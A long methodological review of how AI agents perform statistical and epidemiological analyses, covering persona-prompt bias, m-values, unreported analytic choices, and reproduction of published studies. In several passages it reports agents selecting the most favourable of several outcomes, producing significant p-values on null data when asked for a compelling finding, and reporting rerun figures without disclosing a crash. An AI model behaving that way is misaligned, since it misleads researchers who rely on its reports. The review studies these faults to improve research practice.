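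In the reference set, the middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the specifications that passed review included strongly significant effects in both directions. The middle 95% of the effect estimates covered a range of 0.040, about 2.8 times the average width of a single analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014). If the variation across specifications and the sampling error are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the factor H from the first section would be about 3, within the range that Holzmeister and colleagues found for human analysts.

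This range describes how far apart two published answers to the broad question could be. The uncertainty about any one estimand is probably smaller, because the specifications, like the human teams' analyses, mixed several estimands, and because the calculation counts some sampling error twice.

### Testing the measure

An m-value depends on the reference set. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 specifications are at least as negative as a reported result, giving an m-value of 0.04. A researcher then adds 500 specifications from agents with a more extreme anti-immigration persona, and 50 of these are at least as negative. The total is now 70 of 1,500, and the m-value rises to 0.09. The reported analysis and the data have not changed, but the result no longer looks unusual. Gunsilius and colleagues raise this objection, and Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only for a declared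 reference set.

Miao and colleagues tested this dependence by rebuilding the set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The human results ranked similarly under both sets, with a correlation of 0.93, and the sets agreed 93% of the time on whether an m-value was below 0.05. This is reassuring about the overall ranking but less so about individual results. The original set flagged 13.5% of the human results as below 0.05. If the new set flagged about the same number, it would have missed roughly a quarter of the results flagged by the original. Both sets also came from similar personas, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of using different ones.

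The 13.5% is well above the 5% expected if human researchers had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues take the excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but other explanations fit at least as well. The 42 teams reported 897 results, an average of 21 each, so they were not each picking a single favourite. They were also promised co-authorship whatever they found. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' specifications had also gone through a check that could correct their standard errors, while the human ones had not. Human analysts who did not cluster their standard errors by country would have inflated z-statistics, which would look extreme even without selection.

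An unusual result may be the correct one. In the coffee example, suppose that 980 of 1,000 specifications record smoking as yes or no and 20 record the number of cigarettes. If those 20 give the lowest estimates because they remove more of the confounding, each has an m-value of 0.04 or less. The best analyses would then be flagged as extreme because most of the others are biased. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) makes the related point that poorly justified alternatives can hide a meaningful effect. The review does not solve this problem, because it accepts any defensible analysis without weighing one against another.

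A typical result can equally well be the product of selection. The agent that reported z = −2.63 had tried the same regression on six outcomes and picked the one with the clearest negative estimate. To measure this kind of selection, Gunsilius and colleagues keep the prompt the same and change the data:

1. Draw many random parts of the data, here 16 of the 46 countries at a time.
2. Run the agent's original analysis on each part, and sort the parts by whether the p-value is at least as low as the original one.
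3. Rerun the agent on parts of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
4. Divide the rate at which it does so when the p-value is low by the rate expected overall if there were no effect. Multiply the original p-value by the result.

The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns when the result was favourable and in 32 of 500 when it wasn't. The correction therefore multiplied the p-value by 2.42, raising it from 0.012 to 0.030. The m-value of 0.23 did not reveal this selection, because it measures where a result lies among other results, not how the agent came to report it. The correction assumes that the agent chooses among analyses in much the same way with 16 countries as with 46, but an agent may well be more cautious with less data.

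A low m-value is therefore most useful as a reason to look for the choice that sets the analysis apart, such as using flow instead of stock, and to ask whether that choice is better justified than the usual one. The m-value alone can't settle that question.

### Why a similar prompt had no effect elsewhere

Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues used the same survey and assigned similar beliefs, but only the first group found a clear shift in estimates. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) have also studied how prompts affect statistical work by Claude Code and Codex. Several differences between the two immigration experiments could explain the conflict:

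| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | pro-immigration against anti-immigration | anti-immigration against neutral |
| Search | ten rounds of ten specifications | as many specifications as the agent chose |
| Result compared | the one estimate each agent selected | the average of all estimates in each run |

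Taken alone, the last row could hide a large effect. If an agent fits 50 specifications and reports the most negative one as its main result, the average of the 50 does not change. Averages can therefore help detect a slanted search, but they can't show whether the agent then made a slanted choice among the results. The verdicts that Alizadeh and colleagues recorded are closer to a selected result. They moved slightly towards the assigned belief, but chance could explain the shift.

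Agents with opposed beliefs barely differed in their first ten specifications, and the gap grew as they revised their work with repeated reminders of their perspective. Agents in the other experiment wrote a plan before analysing anything and were not told to keep revising, which would have reduced this source of divergence. Comparing two opposed beliefs also produces a larger gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt.

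But the choice of model matters too, as Gunsilius and colleagues found when they repeated the ten-round experiment with the same persona prompts. They first rebuilt the data, because the published file assigned some respondents to the wrong country and mixed up some outcome columns. The faulty file gave similar results, so these errors don't explain the original finding.

| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive effect | Difference in average z-statistic |
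|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, original study | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | none | none | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | none | none | 0.2 |

The −4.2 comes from a figure in the original study, whose main text gives −5.7. By either number, the effect was large with Sonnet 4.6 and absent in the two newer models, even though those models had to complete all ten rounds and select one result. Zou, who worked on the original study, is also an author of a paper reporting that most published findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months.

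The design and the model therefore probably both contributed to the conflict. The repeat experiment shows that changing the model can be enough to remove the effect, but it did not include Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which came out between the two generations in the table. Running those two models through the ten rounds would show whether they also ignore an assigned belief, or whether the other design gave the belief little chance to affect their results.

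Neither experiment measures how much an ordinary user's reruns would vary, because the gap between opposed personas comes from changing the prompt. For current models, the wording of the request seems to be a bigger risk than an assigned belief. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna simulated data from a job-support programme that had no effect on anything, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. It reported a p-value below 0.05 for 97 of 99 datasets. With the same request, Sonnet 5.5 did so 74% of the time and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 54% of the time. Many researchers would consider that request harmless, and it doesn't assign the agent a belief.

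## Choices that appear in the code but not in the report

The agents that studied coffee and immigration submitted code for only one of their 100 specifications, so comparing the code with the report would not reveal the other 99. Whether a choice counts as unreported therefore depends on where the reader can look. An unreported choice may be:

- in the final code but not in the written report, which makes it a silent decision
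- in the log of the run but not in the final code, like the 99 abandoned specifications
- in no record at all, like the runs a user discarded, or the user's decision to try this model and this prompt

### Counting silent decisions

Three researchers at Columbia University built a tool that finds silent decisions, which they describe in *ForkSCOPE*. They applied it to 223 analyses of the red-card data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced 204 of them for Bertran and colleagues, under all five of their prompts, and human teams had produced the other 19. The tool uses language models and works in four steps:

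1. It sorts every line of a script into lines that carry out an analytic decision and lines that do not, such as those that load files or draw charts. It also divides the report into separate claims.
2. It links each decision in the code to any claim that describes it. A decision with no such claim is silent.
3. It treats decisions from different analyses as the same option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. In doubtful cases it keeps them apart.
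4. It places options in the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script, leaving aside declared robustness checks.

This produced 3,946 decisions, 777 options and 317 forks. The average analysis contained about 18 decisions, of which 7–9%, or one or two, were silent. That rate is low, but it roughly doubled when the researchers used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus to read the analyses, and they have not established which figure is more accurate. The agents were also told to document every choice, so agents without such instructions might leave more choices unreported.

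Few decisions were silent, but the reports often mentioned a decision without specifying it. For example, a sentence about adjusting for player characteristics refers to the covariates, so they are not silent, but a reader can't tell which ones the model contained. From the prose alone, the researchers could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. When the prose did specify a decision, it matched the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for humans. Multiplying these rates suggests that a reader without the code could correctly reconstruct about 59% of an agent's decisions and 45% of a human team's.

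Both percentages are probably too low, because the tool does not extract decisions consistently. Two runs on the same material produced lists of decisions with an overlap between 0.71 and 0.90, where 1 means identical. The tool may therefore have missed some decisions that the prose did report. The comparison with human teams is weaker still, because it covers only 19 teams and the tool was less reliable on their files.

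The researchers checked how decisions were grouped more thoroughly than how code was matched with prose. They built the map twice from scratch, and all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build reappeared in the other. Rare forks were less stable, and the total number of forks varied from about 281 to 317 on identical input. Three of the researchers also judged samples without seeing the tool's answers. Two human judges agreed on options about 82% of the time, and two builds agreed about 85% of the time. None of these checks shows whether a decision marked as silent is absent from the report.

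### Which choices matter and which ones a list misses

A count of unreported choices gives an unmentioned rounding rule the same weight as an unmentioned exclusion. To see which choices mattered, *ForkSCOPE* fitted a statistical model to the agents' verdicts on red cards. The method of calculating standard errors accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the model explained, nearly three times as much as any other choice. The choice of covariates accounted for only about 4%. Omitting the standard-error method from a report therefore probably obscures more about the verdict than omitting a covariate. These shares do not isolate the effect of each choice, partly because the confirmation-seeking prompts influenced both the standard errors and the verdicts.

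About a third of the recovered choices did not fit the fixed list that Bertran and colleagues had used for the soccer runs, and the tool also showed more of what that list missed. *ForkSCOPE*, which starts from the code instead of a list, found nearly all of the main decisions they had listed. But 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often had no counterpart in the list, including several that more than half the analyses had reached. The choices it uncovered included switching off all software warnings and searching for specifications outside the submitted code.

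An agent may fully report a choice that a researcher's list leaves out. Gaps in the list mainly affect people who compare many runs, because two runs can match on every listed choice and still differ in a way that changes the answer.

### Recovering 72 published coefficients

Silent decisions do little harm if readers can guess them, or if a wrong guess makes no difference. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with a paper written by humans, the 2014 study of immigration and social policy that the 73 teams had first reproduced. Claude Code and Codex tried to recover 72 of its coefficients from the survey data. At successive levels of disclosure, they received:

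1. the research question
2. a description of the statistical model
3. the published results as well
4. the original code as well
5. the complete set of materials, with access to the web

At the first level, Claude Code got both the sign and the statistical significance right for 69% of the coefficients, and Codex did so for 78%. Alizadeh and colleagues say these results came from the methods section alone, but elsewhere they define this level as providing only the research question. Once the agents had a description of the regression model, the figures rose to 93% for Claude Code and 98% for Codex.

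Exact agreement was much rarer. An exact match required the same significance marker, and the same odds ratio and z-score to three decimal places. Without the original code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients, even when it had the published results to compare with its own. Codex averaged 39% when it had the published results, but some of its runs matched nearly every coefficient and others almost none. With the code, both agents matched every coefficient, apart from one significance marker that the original paper had misprinted.

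Alizadeh and colleagues looked into the remaining errors and found four choices that neither the paper nor its supplement had explained:

- how to treat the number 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the 1996 question about household income
- how to code self-employment for people outside the labour force
- how to convert each wave's education codes into the paper's three categories
- which country to use as the reference for the country terms in the regression

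Misreading the income code can greatly distort the average. Suppose 990 people have an average income of 30,000 and ten give no answer, which is coded as 999,996. An agent that treats that code as an income will calculate an average of about 39,700. The choice of reference country, however, ordinarily does not affect the immigration coefficients, because it changes only the terms for the countries. Different defensible ways of making the four choices changed the number of respondents by up to about 1,000 for each outcome.

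The four choices may not explain all of the mismatches. The researchers did not test whether adding them to the instructions one at a time improved the matches. The original code also showed that the analysis was done in Stata, while some agents wrote Python programs, whose results could differ in the third decimal place. The test was also easier than working from the paper alone, because the researchers had given the agents some of the codes for education and self-employment.

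In this paper, the unreported choices mostly affected the exact numbers and seldom changed the direction or significance of a result. A reader would need the code to check a particular odds ratio, but not to find out whether immigration is associated with lower support. Researchers who try to rebuild health studies from their written methods also find that choices are missing.

### Filling the gaps in one team's analysis

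Bertran and colleagues similarly gave agents the specification documented by Pope and Pope, one of the human teams in the red-card study, and let them settle whatever it left open. The agents could also depart from the specification where they saw good reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the undocumented choices did not change the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues infer that this specification left little room for undocumented choices to affect the result.

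The inference holds for the choices on which the agents differed, but it does not cover defaults that every agent adopts, such as the variance ratio among the Opus agents in the market study. The original estimate is a partial check on such defaults, because Pope and Pope filled the gaps in their own way and reached a similar figure. But their estimate is one team's analysis of a famous dataset, and the models may have known the published results.

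Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a larger test with less reassuring results, used agents to examine ten published papers from a leading management journal. For each paper, one agent listed the options at each decision point, another judged which were valid, and others ran the approved combinations and checked the code. In all, the agents listed 1,857 options and ran 1,755 specifications.

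Most specifications kept the published sign of the main result in nine of the ten papers, but most kept both the sign and statistical significance in only two. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The published texts mostly did not mention the choices that could overturn their conclusions. Five papers included an explicit assurance of robustness that did not hold in their own data.

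These figures don't describe management research in general, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of the papers at random. Whether a result survived also depended partly on which standard errors an AI agent judged appropriate. In one paper, the agent rejected the original clustering method as invalid, so the low survival rate reflects a disputed correction as well as arbitrary choices.

The ten papers also show that a paper can state accurately how it defined its outcome without mentioning that the usual alternative reverses the conclusion. Comparing code with prose would miss this omission because the choice itself is reported. An agent's report can have the same fault even if it discloses every choice.

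### What agents make easier to inspect

Unreported choices are easier to find in an agent's work than in most human work, because an agent's run normally leaves a script behind. The project files for the red-card study covered 31 human teams, only 19 of which had deposited a script. In *ForkSCOPE*, extracting the decisions from scripts cost $1.91 per analysis, so a journal could afford to do it for every submission.

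Agents have a bigger advantage over human analysts in recording abandoned specifications. Few human analysts keep a record of every model they try, but the software that runs an agent can save each command and its output. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could spot searches for a favourable specification because it read such transcripts.

Such a transcript is better evidence than a log the agent writes itself. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to record row counts, implementation decisions and errors, and to report failed models, but an agent can omit things from its log just as it can from its report. A plan written in advance can't replace a transcript either. Judging by the outcomes and immigration measures in their plans, human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as they had planned, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many.

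Even a full transcript may not reveal that the agent skipped a step, such as trimming extreme values in the market data. Comparing many analyses can reveal the omission, unless all of them skip the step. *ForkSCOPE* treats "never reached this fork" as one of the options, so a run that skips a common step stands out.

Discarded agent runs are probably harder to detect than discarded studies by human teams. If a group had several teams each carry out a whole study and published only one result, the work would take months and many people would know about it. One person can run an agent ten times in a day and delete nine of the folders. The remaining folder may contain perfect code, a full transcript and a report that describes both accurately, with no sign of the other nine runs.

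### Which remedy reaches which choices

Publishing the code and the full transcript would reveal unreported decisions and abandoned specifications, if someone reads them. Neither would show how many other runs there were, and the code alone would not show what the user asked for, which is why Bertran and colleagues call for publishing prompts too.

An experiment with the NHANES health survey shows why listing choices is not enough. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) had two agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex analyze vitamin D and depression. They told one to produce an analysis in which people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms, and the other to produce one that showed no association. Both agents had to list every analytic choice they made.

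The first agent found that depression scores, on a scale of 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006). The second found no association (p = 0.855). These results differ mostly in statistical significance, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting discoveries. The second agent's 95% confidence interval for the same 10 nanomoles runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate.

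A complete list of the second agent's choices would show that it ignored the survey's sampling design and adjusted for very little, but it might not show that the user told it to do both so that it would find nothing. The published prompt would show this. Readers would still have to trust that the user had not tried five other prompts first. Announcing the prompt, the model and the number of runs in advance would make such selection harder, though a dishonest user could still do the runs before the announcement.

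Reporting many runs shows how typical the published result is, which the m-value expresses as a number, and gives a user less to gain from deleting an awkward run. It works only if the user reports all the runs, and it does not reveal a default that all the runs share. When Gao and Xiao gave their question about trading volume to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who ran only Codex would have seen almost no sign that the question had two answers.

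Gao and Xiao therefore recommend having one agent list the options once, then running every combination that a second agent approves. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, this cost a median of $56 per paper. This method can show that a choice matters even if every run of the original agent would have made it the same way and the original report never mentioned it. However, it doesn't test options that the first agent fails to list.

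Fa and Culjak propose that researchers publish each claim with their best attempt to refute it. Journals would require an analysis package that runs, and reviewers would use an agent to try to refute the main claim. This has an advantage over every form of disclosure because the reviewer needs only the claim and the data, and does not have to trust the original user's account of the analysis. If dropping one group of patients eliminates the result, the reviewer's agent can discover that even if the report didn't mention the group.

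But an agent that tries to refute a claim has as much freedom as one that tries to support it. The second vitamin D agent had much the same task as a refuter, and it reached a null result with a cruder analysis than the first agent's. A null result reached this way is weak evidence about vitamin D. Reviewers would have to judge whether each test is valid before they see its result, as Gao and Xiao's agents did with their options. They would also have to check the code. In the ten-paper study, one agent built a placebo test (a test for an effect where none should exist) that was contaminated by the real effect. Another agent caught the mistake, which would otherwise have produced a plausible number.

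When a user selects a p-value from many runs, its meaning depends on how many runs there were and how the user chose among them, and even a sound attempt at refutation can't restore that meaning. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing the result on new data. NHANES collects data in successive cycles, so a researcher could run the published script unchanged on people who were not in the original survey. The choices would then be fixed before anyone saw the new data, and the new p-value would not depend on how many earlier runs the user had discarded.

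## Rebuilding health studies from their written methods

Most epidemiologists publish a description of their methods but not the script needed to rerun the study. The cohort is often the hardest part to rebuild from that description. Hospitals and insurers keep records for treatment and billing, so no field identifies "a patient with lung disease who has just started this drug". An analyst has to assemble that group from dated codes for diagnoses, visits and prescriptions, and two careful analysts can program the same written rule differently.

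### Nine teams and one cohort

Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible variability*, asked nine teams to rebuild the cohort of a 2021 study from its text. The study examined GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes medicine, in people with both type 2 diabetes and a chronic lung disease. It found that hospital admissions for lung disease were about half as frequent among people taking the drugs (a hazard ratio of 0.52). The organisers chose it partly because it described its methods so fully, with diagnosis codes, a flow chart and a diagram of the time windows.

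The 54 participants had one day. Every team included someone who knew the cohort-building software well and an epidemiologist or clinical expert. The organisers gave every team the same lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so the teams only had to turn the written rules into logic. The organisers also worked with the original study's author to build a reference version, which applied ten criteria to 570,664 people who had started a GLP-1 drug and kept 6,196 of them.

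No team reproduced the reference cohort. On average, a team matched it on four of the ten criteria, and the teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 people. All nine teams handled the age limit and the required year of earlier records correctly. They differed most over rules that combined several conditions. For example, patients needed one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with diabetes and lung disease, shown by diagnoses or by dispensed medication. A team had to decide whether a prescription was enough without a diagnosis, whether both diseases had to appear at the same visit, and whether the day of the first GLP-1 dose belonged to "the year before" it. In the reference version, only 7.8% of people starting the drug met the lung-disease criterion, so a slightly looser reading could admit many more people.

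The cohorts also contained different people. Ostropolets and colleagues compared them using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of people in both cohorts divided by the number in at least one. The best match to the reference scored 35%, and one team's cohort included nobody from the reference. The cohort of 63,619 was so large that it could not have scored above 10% even if it had included everyone in the reference.

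The experiment covered one study and lasted one working day, and nobody estimated the drug's effect in the nine cohorts. It therefore shows that experts disagree about who belongs in a study, but not how much that disagreement changes the estimated effect.

### What happens to the estimates

In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) rebuilt 150 published studies using the same American insurance and British primary-care databases as the original researchers, without looking at the published results. For the 118 studies that compared treatments, they divided the original hazard ratio (or similar measure) by their own. The median ratio was 1.0, the middle half ran from 0.9 to 1.1, and the full range was 0.3 to 2.1.

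Conclusions matched less well than those figures suggest. The two estimates pointed in the same direction in 82% of studies, and the confidence intervals also agreed in 61%. In 16%, one p-value was 0.01 or less and the other was above 0.05.

In 21% of the studies, the rebuilt cohort was less than half or more than twice the size of the original, but the estimates agreed about as well in those studies as in the rest. This is probably because a hazard ratio compares two groups selected by the same rules. A rule that admits too many people enlarges both groups and may not change the hazard ratio. The thirtyfold range of cohort sizes among the nine teams is therefore poor evidence of a similar range in their answers. Differences in cohort size would matter more in a study of how common a disease is, because the result there is the number of people counted.

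Wang and colleagues had to guess many details of the studies they reproduced. They checked the reporting of 250 studies, and only three described entry dates, exclusions, exposure, outcomes, follow-up and covariates fully enough to require no assumptions. At most 55% of the relevant studies explained how they turned prescriptions into periods of use, which requires a rule for early refills and gaps. Only 7% of the reproduced studies referred to any analysis code.

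For the ten worst mismatches, the team found three kinds of problem:

- The paper was vague about when researchers had measured something relative to a patient's entry into the study, or gave no detailed rule for measuring it.
- The text, tables, diagrams and appendices contradicted one another.
- The database had changed. Some providers revise past years of data, and papers rarely identify the version.

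In one study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, the rebuilt result depended heavily on which diagnoses counted as outcomes. According to the text, only the primary discharge diagnosis counted, but the validation paper it cited had used diagnoses in any position. The original hazard ratio was 0.6 times the rebuilt one under the first rule and 1.4 times under the second. Changing the rule therefore changed the rebuilt estimate by a factor of about 2.3, and neither version reproduced the published result.

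No single missing detail predicted which studies would fail. Writing to the original researchers helped only a little. Although 53% replied, only 26 of the 150 clarified the unclear points or accepted the team's assumptions. Publishing code would have resolved many of the ambiguities, but not the differences caused by changes in the databases.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt each study once and settled doubtful points by discussion, so their results show how much one careful reading differs from the original, but not how much several independent readings would differ from one another. *The reliability of replications* comes closer to measuring that, although it concerns immigration and policy preferences instead of health. In it, 85 teams tried to reproduce one study's results and were randomly assigned to receive either the code or only a description. Teams with the code matched the sign and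 significance of 95.7% of the results, compared with 89.3% for teams without it. The gap was much wider for matches to the second decimal place (76.9% and 48.1%).

### Writing the analysis as a trial

Target trial emulation tries to remove ambiguity earlier, when researchers frame the question. They write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, and then imitate it with existing records. The protocol forces them to settle many choices, but not all:

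| Part of the protocol | What it settles | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | who may enter, judged on facts known at the start | which codes prove a diagnosis, and how many visits it takes |
| Treatment strategies | what each group does, and for how long | how long a gap between prescriptions counts as stopping |
| Assignment | that the groups must be comparable, and which confounders to adjust for | how to measure and code those confounders |
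| Time zero and follow-up | when counting starts and ends | how to treat events on the first day |
| Outcome | which event counts | the code list, and whether secondary diagnoses count |
| Estimand | the effect of starting a treatment or of staying on it, as a ratio or a difference | little, if the researchers state it in full |
| Analysis plan | the type of model | missing values, and the functional form of each covariate |

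Functional form is how a covariate enters the model. Age, for instance, can enter as a straight line, a curve or a set of ten-year bands.

Time zero is the moment at which a person qualifies, joins a treatment group and starts to be followed. Getting it wrong can make a treatment with no effect appear to have one. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital, and half of them will start a useless drug six months later if they are still alive. In each half-year, 10% of those still alive die. Of the 500 future users, 50 die before their first dose, so an analyst who sorts patients by whether they ever took the drug will count those 50 as non-users. By the end of the year, 45 of the 450 users (10%) and 145 of the 550 non-users (26%) have died, so the drug appears to cut deaths by 62%. A trial would start following both groups on the same day, and an analyst imitating one would have to do the same.

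The method would also have exposed the problem in the marriage study, where some of the sixteen analyses counted illnesses from before the first interview and others didn't. A trial's outcomes can't include a heart attack that happened before the trial began, which rules out the cross-sectional analyses. Researchers running a trial also can't assign someone to have been married for 30 years. They could only enrol single people and assign some of them to marry. To write the protocol, the organisers would have had to choose between the effect of getting married and the effect of a long marriage, a choice they had left to the analysts.

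But a protocol written in prose leaves room for different readings. The diabetes study had already stated its entry event, criteria and time windows, and the nine teams still built nine different cohorts. Software also can't always express the criteria. *Implementation of inclusion and exclusion criteria in clinical studies* covered 223 written criteria, and only 51% could be entered directly into ATLAS, the program the nine teams had used.

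When a protocol is modelled on a real trial, researchers can also compare their estimate with the trial's result. This can reveal a bias that every analyst shares, which comparing analysts with one another cannot do. *TrialCalibre* (Habibdoust and Song, 2025) proposes a team of agents that would make this comparison and then use the difference to adjust an estimate for a new use of the same drug. The paper describes a design and reports no results.

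### Agents with a protocol or a methods section

Other researchers have tested agents on related tasks. In four of the five evaluations below, the agent started from a written method or protocol in at least some runs.

| Evaluation | Model | Task | Main result | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's studies | GPT-4o | reproduce 35 findings from five papers | 53% of findings per paper, on average | none reported |
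| RWE-bench | six, the best being Claude Sonnet 4 | rebuild 162 hospital studies | 39.9% fully correct | three per task, averaged |
| Eye clinic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plan and run a survival analysis | similar medians, varying hazard ratios | three per condition, listed separately |
| Insurance claims | not named in the abstract | estimate how common six conditions are | consistent with published figures | none reported |
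| VirtualTrialHarness | GPT-5.1 in the main test | build cohorts from 24 protocols | 95.1% fully correct in complex databases | two per task, pooled |

All the named models in the table now have successors. The oldest is GPT-4o. In *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility*, Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o agents the abstract and methods section of each Alzheimer's paper. The researchers also picked out the likely variables and answered the agents' requests for approval, so the runs were not fully autonomous. The agents left out adjustments for age, sex and education in one study and used six of twelve cognitive tests in another. Some of the missing details were in earlier papers that the methods sections cited but the agents never saw.

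Scoring by direction hid large numerical gaps. In one paper, 71.6% of white and 57.9% of Black participants met the criteria for mild cognitive impairment. The agents got 48.9% and 41.3%. White participants met the criteria more often in both sets of results, so Dobbins and colleagues counted that claim as reproduced.

*Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces RWE-bench, a benchmark built from published studies of one American hospital's records. An agent received the background and methods of a study and had to reconstruct its cohort and results. To succeed, it had to answer every multiple-choice question correctly and match the direction and significance of every statistical result. The best agent succeeded on 39.9% of the studies.

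People don't reproduce every study from its text either. On single effect estimates, the best agent matched direction and significance 60% of the time, close to the 61% that Wang and colleagues reported for a similar criterion. The two figures come from different studies and databases, and the agent got no credit for an estimate if it had first chosen the wrong multiple-choice answer. So the figures don't establish that agents equal experts, but they do suggest that some of the agents' failures come from details the papers left out.

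The software framework around the model also mattered. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of the studies in one framework, 10% in another and 1% in a third, where it often stopped after its first answer to ask whether it should continue. Li, He and colleagues ran every task three times but report averages with standard errors. A success rate of 40% could mean that the agent always solves the same 40% of studies, or that it solves each study 40% of the time. Rerunning the agent would change the answer only in the second case, and readers can't tell from an average which case applies.

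### One model, one plan, two answers

The eye-clinic evaluation does list its runs separately. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) describes tests on records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The agent received outcome definitions and wrote its own analysis plan in nine runs, and was given a detailed plan in nine others. Each set of nine included three runs with each of three versions of the Claude software.

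For the outcome of reaching good vision, seven of the nine runs without a plan produced a cohort of 5,794 eyes instead of the original study's 5,978. The agent had written "less than" where the original had "less than or equal to", or the reverse, which changed how it handled eyes exactly on a boundary. All six runs in two of the software versions made this mistake, so a user who reran the agent in either version would have taken the repeated number as confirmation. In this case the mistake had little effect on the median time to good vision, which was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run.

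With the detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs got the cohort size right, but their hazard ratios fell into two groups. In the original study, for every five more letters patients could read on an eye chart at the start, their rate of reaching good vision was 43% higher (a hazard ratio of 1.434). Four of the eight runs gave hazard ratios between 1.430 and 1.436, and the other four between 1.219 and 1.264. Even three runs that used the same software differed, giving 1.260, 1.219 and 1.430.

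Keane attributes most of the low figures to the agent including the number of eye injections in the model, although the plan had told it to leave that variable out. But some runs that included the variable produced correct estimates, so other coding differences must have contributed. These are mistakes, not defensible alternatives. Although the precise plan removed one source of variation, the agent introduced another by not following it.

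The written results mostly matched the logs. In one exception, a script crashed and the agent reported figures from a corrected rerun without mentioning the change. A reader checking the report against the crashed script would have been looking at code that did not produce the reported figures.

An analysis could also match the original and still be unsound. The original model did not account for the fact that two eyes can belong to one patient, and neither did the agents' analyses, although the agents had not seen the original code.

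### Claims data and synthetic hospitals

Frisch, Fronstin and Zema (2026), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research*, used an agent to estimate the prevalence of six conditions, including Parkinson's disease and bladder cancer, from American insurance claims. Its estimates were consistent with published ones and with those from conventional programming. A person approved the question, data extraction, statistical plan and output plan before each step began, and an independent programmer reviewed the code. The result supports supervised use, but it does not show what the agent would have chosen alone or what it would choose if run again.

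*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choices that a trial protocol leaves open. The system gives an agent written rules about local records, such as how to tell a drug that a nurse administered from one that a doctor only ordered, and shows each rule at the step where it applies. In complex synthetic databases, the agent built every required cohort table correctly in 137 of 144 attempts, after the researchers had clarified one requirement. It succeeded in 87 of 144 attempts when the same rules were available only through a search tool, and in none when it had no rules.

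These results show that writing down the remaining choices helps a great deal, at least when there is one right answer and the rules lead to it. They also show that a working program is weak evidence of a correct cohort. A rival system adapted for the test produced working programs in 41 of 48 attempts but a fully correct cohort in only one. Across all the databases, clarification turned 19 of the main system's failures into successes, but it also turned 11 successes into failures.

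The two runs per task could have shown some variation, but the researchers pooled them. They also tested the system on eight tasks with real hospital records, using a smaller model, and all eight cohorts were correct. But they had developed the local rules on the same tasks and ran each task only once, so that test can't show how well the system would do on new tasks or how much its runs would differ. They didn't compare effect estimates across runs in any of these tests.

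### The comparison nobody seems to have made

Neither the study with sixteen human teams nor the one in which agents analysed coffee and health in NHANES included both agents and human epidemiologists. No published study appears to have given the same cohort question to many independent agents and a group of human epidemiologists, then compared the spread of their answers.

The closest match is a social science study, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which compared repeated reanalyses by language models with human reanalyses of the same studies. The models' estimates fell within 0.20 of the original effect size in 65% of studies, and the human estimates did in 66%. The models' estimates generally varied widely where the human estimates did. This suggests that some questions are open for both people and models, but it doesn't show whether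 the same holds for building a cohort from medical records.

The marriage question would be a good place to find out, because a human baseline already exists. Researchers could give agents the same six waves of the SHARE survey and the same request, in three versions:

1. The organisers' original sentence.
2. A protocol that fixes who enters, when follow-up starts and ends, which events count, which confounders to adjust for, and the estimand, for example the ratio of ten-year risks. It would compare people who were already married with people who had never married, since SHARE probably contains too few late weddings to imitate a trial of marrying.
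3. The same protocol with the finished cohort file.

Any drop in spread from the first version to the second would show how much the wording had contributed, and any further drop in the third would show how much cohort building had. Human teams would also have to work on all three versions, because the existing sixteen analyses cover only the first.

Each of three models from different companies could do 50 runs per version, with a neutral prompt and default settings. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers, and 50 runs of each would separate differences between models from differences between runs of the same model. The researchers should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Because the human results are now in print, they should also cut off web access and ask each model what it remembers of the published study. A second question on the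 same data, with no published answer, would be a better safeguard.

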